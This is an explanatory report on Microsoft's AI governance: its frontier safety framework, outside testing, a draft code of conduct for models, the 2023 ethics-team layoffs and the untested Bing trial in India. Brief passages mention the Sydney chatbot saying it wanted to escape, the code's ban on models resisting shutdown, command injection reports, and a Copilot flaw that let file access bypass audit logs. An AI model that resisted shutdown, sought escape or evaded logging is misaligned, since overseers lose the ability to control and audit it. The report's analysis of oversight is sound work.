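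Staff may have tested MAI-Thinking-1 further between June and the public preview. In its 2026 report, Microsoft lists harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the main concerns for the model, but gives it no rating from low to critical. Microsoft has promised to publish such ratings, so the absence of one suggests that the model never had a deeper assessment.

### Models from OpenAI and other companies

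Microsoft says the framework governs "first party" frontier models, meaning its own. When it sells access to a model from OpenAI or another developer, it applies the full procedure only if it has fine-tuned that model with more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

Developers often keep that figure secret. When they do, Microsoft uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For an outside model that took 10²⁶ operations, an actual third would be ten times higher, so the default is stricter for the largest models. The default is still very high, at nearly half the estimated computing for MAI-Thinking-1's base model, and a team that adapts an outside model for an office product is unlikely to approach it.

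For most outside models, Microsoft depends on the developer's own assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's, covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The two companies also have a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft still reviews the products it builds on these models, and its Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct sets rules for customers. These controls may stop much misuse. But MAI-Thinking-1 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on every benchmark for which Microsoft AI gives both scores, so Microsoft's most demanding procedure covers its own models but not stronger ones that it sells.

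### Outside testing and grading

Microsoft has a Memorandum of Understanding with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a Collaboration Agreement with the UK AI Security Institute. Both let government evaluators with national security expertise test its models and systems, including by trying to bypass safeguards, and advise the company. Over the past year Microsoft also worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Crampton's office could not easily hire such expertise itself. But Microsoft does not say which models the evaluators tested, what they found or whether their advice ever delayed a release.

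METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Microsoft's framework among twelve published by AI developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' policies on criteria in four areas. The median scores were 16% for identifying risks, 17% for analysing them, 21% for treating them and 20% for governance. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached only 54%.

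These medians describe the industry, and Microsoft's framework could be better or worse. Such grades also measure a company's written policy, which may be stricter or looser than its actual practice. They are most useful for spotting changes in commitments, and the study found that some had weakened over time without clear justification. Microsoft revised its own framework two months later and said it had changed the timing of deeper assessments to align with "emerging industry standards". That explanation is not very reassuring if other developers are loosening their commitments too. The company says the revision reflected feedback from people inside and outside Microsoft, but it doesn't name any critic or respond to a particular grade.

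### The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. Unlike the framework, which tells employees how to test a model, the code describes how the models themselves should behave. Mustafa Suleyman, the unit's chief executive, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models would never resist correction or shutdown, would communicate in ways people can understand, and would treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if it helped them finish a task. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development from 2027, too late to apply to MAI-Thinking-1.

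Microsoft applies its wider AI governance programme to every model it develops, so a model trained on the code would still have to meet the Standard and, if in scope, go through the framework's tests. Good training does not prove that a model will behave well, so someone still has to check whether it accepts shutdown when it has a reason not to.

The framework lists loss of control but sets no threshold for it. The draft code could supply a simple one, since it would count any resistance to shutdown as a failure. If the office made that a condition for release, Suleyman's unit would have to show that its models don't resist shutdown. For now, the code is a draft from the unit that builds the models, and the framework leaves release decisions to executives.

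## The 2023 ethics-team layoffs and other tests of the office's influence

Microsoft's rules leave the hardest release decisions to executives, so much depends on how those executives act when caution would delay a release. The best public evidence comes from 2022 and early 2023, when Microsoft was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. During that time, the company disbanded a team of ethics specialists and tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before a joint safety board had approved it.

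### What the ethics and society team did

The ethics and society team belonged to Microsoft's artificial intelligence organisation, not to the Office of Responsible AI. The organisation's corporate vice president, John Montgomery, later told the team's members that the company was closing the team. Crampton reported to Brad Smith in May 2023, as she wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). Her office probably survived partly because the executives under pressure to ship AI products did not run it.

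The office wrote principles and rules, and the ethics team showed designers how to apply them. A former member told the technology newsletter Platformer that people would read the office's principles and say they didn't know how these applied. The team also created rules where none existed, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which broke the news of the closure. One of its tools was Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause and discussed them while they could still change it. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

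By 2022 some of this work may have looked redundant, because the second Responsible AI Standard had turned the principles into required steps and product groups had their own champions. But a standard is least useful for harms that no rule covers yet, and the team's last big project, on OpenAI's models, dealt with several of those.

### From thirty people to none

In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people, and most of the others moved to different parts of Microsoft. Montgomery then told the team, in a meeting of which Platformer obtained audio, that the pressure from Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast was "very very high", and that this was why much of the team was moving. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying the team had always worried about the company's negative effects on society and that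 these effects were significant. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same".

He also told them that the team was "evolving" rather than going away. More of the work would happen inside the product teams, and the central hub would hand over some of its responsibilities. About five months later, on March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time.

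The recording is unusually good evidence about the October decision because it is an executive explaining it to his own staff, not a later account by people who had lost their jobs. It is weaker evidence about the March layoffs. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, pointed out that large technology companies were all cutting staff that spring and that roles that looked redundant were an obvious target. Microsoft had already taken most of the team's people, and it might have closed the remaining team of seven mainly to save money.

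Scott's role is the most uncomfortable detail for the office because he co-led the Responsible AI Council, which oversees Microsoft's safeguards, and was also, by Montgomery's account, one of the two people demanding speed. Nothing in the recording shows that Scott ordered the cuts. But by then the potential conflict between safeguards and commercial goals in Microsoft's structure had affected an actual team. Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

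### The Bing Image Creator memo

Before the closure, the team had been studying the risks of adding OpenAI's technology across Microsoft's products. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written prompts. Testers had found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned that this could hurt artists financially and that artists' complaints could damage Microsoft's brand.

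The team suggested that Microsoft could block prompts that named living artists, or build a marketplace that offered an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name. It also objected to OpenAI's terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they generated. The team thought this "ethically suspect" when the system had in effect copied someone else's picture.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal and launched the tool in its test countries anyway. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had prompted further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made other changes, but its published reply does not identify any. A filter on names would not have fully solved the problem, because users could describe a style without naming anyone,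 but it would have been a visible concession to the people the team was worried about.

The memo also shows that a design team could raise problems the office's formal reviews might miss. None of the Sensitive Uses criteria obviously covers an illustrator's income, though a reviewer might stretch "life opportunities" to include it. The ethics team could examine a problem without first matching it to a criterion. But it could not insist on a solution, and it may have emphasized damage to the brand because that argument was most likely to persuade the people who could.

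### Microsoft's reply and the staff numbers

Microsoft argued that it had moved the work, not abandoned it. In its first statement, the company said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in Crampton's office. In a second statement, to Meyer, it said the office had grown in scale and scope and was reviewing sensitive cases for the whole company.

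Crampton gave the fullest account in her May 2023 post. She wrote that in 2022 Microsoft had invested further in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models to customers, and had moved former ethics and society members into user research and design teams. It then made the "hard decision" to wind down the rest of the ethics and society team, which affected seven people. That number is accurate but covers only the last reduction in a team that once had 30 people.

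She also gave the only detailed count of Microsoft's responsible AI staff from around the time of the layoffs.

| Group | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and society team | 2020 | About 30 |
| Ethics and society team | After the October 2022 reorganisation | About 7 |
| Ethics and society team | After March 6, 2023 | 0 |
| All responsible AI staff | May 2023 | Nearly 350 |
| Of these, full-time | May 2023 | 129 |
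| Of these, with other duties as well | May 2023 | About 220 |

Most of the people in the larger figure, which makes the programme look well staffed, do this work alongside another job. At its 2020 size, the ethics team would have equalled almost a quarter of the full-time total. Crampton wrote that the number had grown since 2017 but gave no earlier figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft had more full-time specialists after the reorganisation than before it.

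The numbers are evidence against the charge that Microsoft had stopped caring about the subject, but not really against the employees' complaint that nobody would now have the job of looking at a whole product and asking whom it might hurt. Crampton replied that a single team or discipline was never going to be enough. Her argument has considerable merit, because thirty people could not follow every product at a company of Microsoft's size, and a specialist who sits with the designers hears about a bad idea earlier than one who visits. But that specialist, like the champions, may find it harder to object.

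Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across the organisation when she visited several years earlier. She thought the arrangement was probably not stable in the long term without the extra team at the centre. Microsoft still had Crampton's office at the centre, so her worry holds only if rules and case reviews are a poor substitute for the ethics team's work. Judging by the Image Creator memo, they at least differed from that work.

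Microsoft puts more weight on training in its 2026 report. The company reports that 99% of employees have completed its latest business conduct course, which covers responsible AI prominently, and that one internal programme has held more than 45 sessions on the subject since January, with over 4,000 attendees. These figures measure the training's reach, but they are little help in judging how many employees have the time or standing to challenge a launch.

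### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The Deployment Safety Board was a more formal check than the ethics team, because it was supposed to act before a model reached the public. Microsoft (2023) described it to the British government ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI established the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels above which a model needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, using Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

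The office's rules therefore fed into the process, but Microsoft did not name the board's members or say whether Crampton's staff were among them.

In February 2023 Bing's chatbot, known by its internal code name, Sydney, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported soon afterwards that users in India seemed to have used the same chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that in late 2020 it had begun testing a chat feature there "based on earlier models". The part of the statement that Semafor quoted did not mention GPT-4.

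Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a different account to The New York Times in June 2024, in a story that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said that Microsoft quietly started testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said people had told him that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. According to him, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

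Much of this was second-hand, and Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied it, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it.

In a letter to OpenAI that August, the American lawmakers Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote that Microsoft had at first denied the test, then reversed itself after Kokotajlo's report and press scrutiny. They referred to Microsoft's "admission" that an early version of GPT-4 had been in use in India before safety approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, places the admission after that investigation. That date must be wrong, because the lawmakers' letter is twenty months older.

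The New Yorker's account, as Madhyamam summarises it, is harsher on Microsoft than Kokotajlo's, saying that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. This fits an earlier Wall Street Journal story, summarised in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023), that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against moving too fast. The incident also reflects badly on OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher there, told the New Yorker that it had been "kind of completely ignored".

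Microsoft had a general argument for testing products on the public. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," its vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes and criticises the remark. The center would rather companies kept such systems in the lab until they are safe. Mehdi had a point, because Roose drew out behaviour that embarrassed the company even though, by Microsoft's account, its experts had red-teamed the chatbot many times before the limited preview. But a public trial is much easier to defend when users know they are part of it and the people responsible for safety have agreed to it. By the New Yorker's account, the test in India met neither condition.

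The change on record is that Microsoft limited the number of exchanges in each Bing chat session to stop conversations from drifting. It is unclear whether the two companies also tightened the board's procedure. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI about this and about the circumstances that would allow a product to skip review.

None of these accounts describes any role for the Office of Responsible AI in the decision. The office may have objected and been overruled, agreed, or not learned of it until later. The case does show that a written approval requirement backed by two companies did not stop a product team that wanted to go ahead. Shaw's mistaken denial is also worrying, because if he made it in good faith, Microsoft's spokesman did not know, about two years later, which model the company had given to the public.

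### Reports from outside after release

The Indian test became public because a former employee of another company talked to a newspaper. Microsoft has its own channels for reporting problems with AI. Outsiders can report flaws to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates them and works with the product team on a fix. Since October 2023 the company has also paid rewards for some of these reports, at first up to $15,000 for flaws in Bing's AI features.

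Microsoft says the center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated over 600 of them, about one in eighteen, to full AI safety or security cases. The most common subjects were malicious use, weapons of mass destruction and command injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions for the system to carry out. Microsoft sorts the cases by impact. The numbers below are based on a total of exactly 600 cases.

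| Classification | Share of cases | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | 28.0% | 168 |
| Information disclosure | 21.3% | 128 |
| AI-derived harm | 13.0% | 78 |
| Spoofing | 7.8% | 47 |
| Not a safety harm | 7.4% | 44 |
| Microsoft could not reproduce the problem | 4.5% | 27 |
| All others | 18.0% | 108 |

About 40% of the escalated cases were not vulnerabilities or safety harms, or Microsoft could not reproduce them. The remaining 360 or so presumably involved real problems. They are evidence that outsiders use the channel and that Microsoft's checks before release miss some problems, as any company's would.

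The number of reports doesn't measure how safe the products are, because it also depends on how many people are looking and what they can earn by it. It could rise because of a better reward programme as easily as because of worse software. A person who comes to depend on a chatbot, or who never learns that an AI system affected a decision about them, is unlikely to write to a security center. The categories describe the type of damage, not the product's history. Judging Crampton's office would require knowing how many of the 360 were in products that had passed its review, and whether the reviewers had foreseen the problem.

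Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on to see who has accessed what. A separate logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million security records for signs of abuse. It found no evidence that anyone had harmed a customer this way, and it repaired the log. In 2025 the company also wrote standard procedures for 13 kinds of AI incident, and its security, product and legal teams rehearse them.

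### Employees who want to object

A security center is built to handle software flaws, so an employee who thinks that a launch is reckless, or that a colleague has bypassed a safety board, needs a different channel. Microsoft says that over the past year it updated its whistleblower policy and process, partly to cover concerns about AI, and that it wants employees to feel confident about raising them. In that account, the company does not describe the new terms or say how many people have used them.

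Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI how many reports its own hotline had received, how many had reached the board of directors, what had come of them, and whether the company had punished anyone for reporting. Microsoft could publish answers to the same four questions about AI concerns without naming any employees.

The policy's scope matters as much as the numbers. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who has represented the OpenAI whistleblowers without charge, told The New York Times that traditional protections usually apply to reports of illegal activity. Many of the risks that worry AI staff don't involve breaking the law. The ethics team members who thought Bing Image Creator was unfair to artists had no clear crime to report, and perhaps the people who knew about the test in India didn't either.
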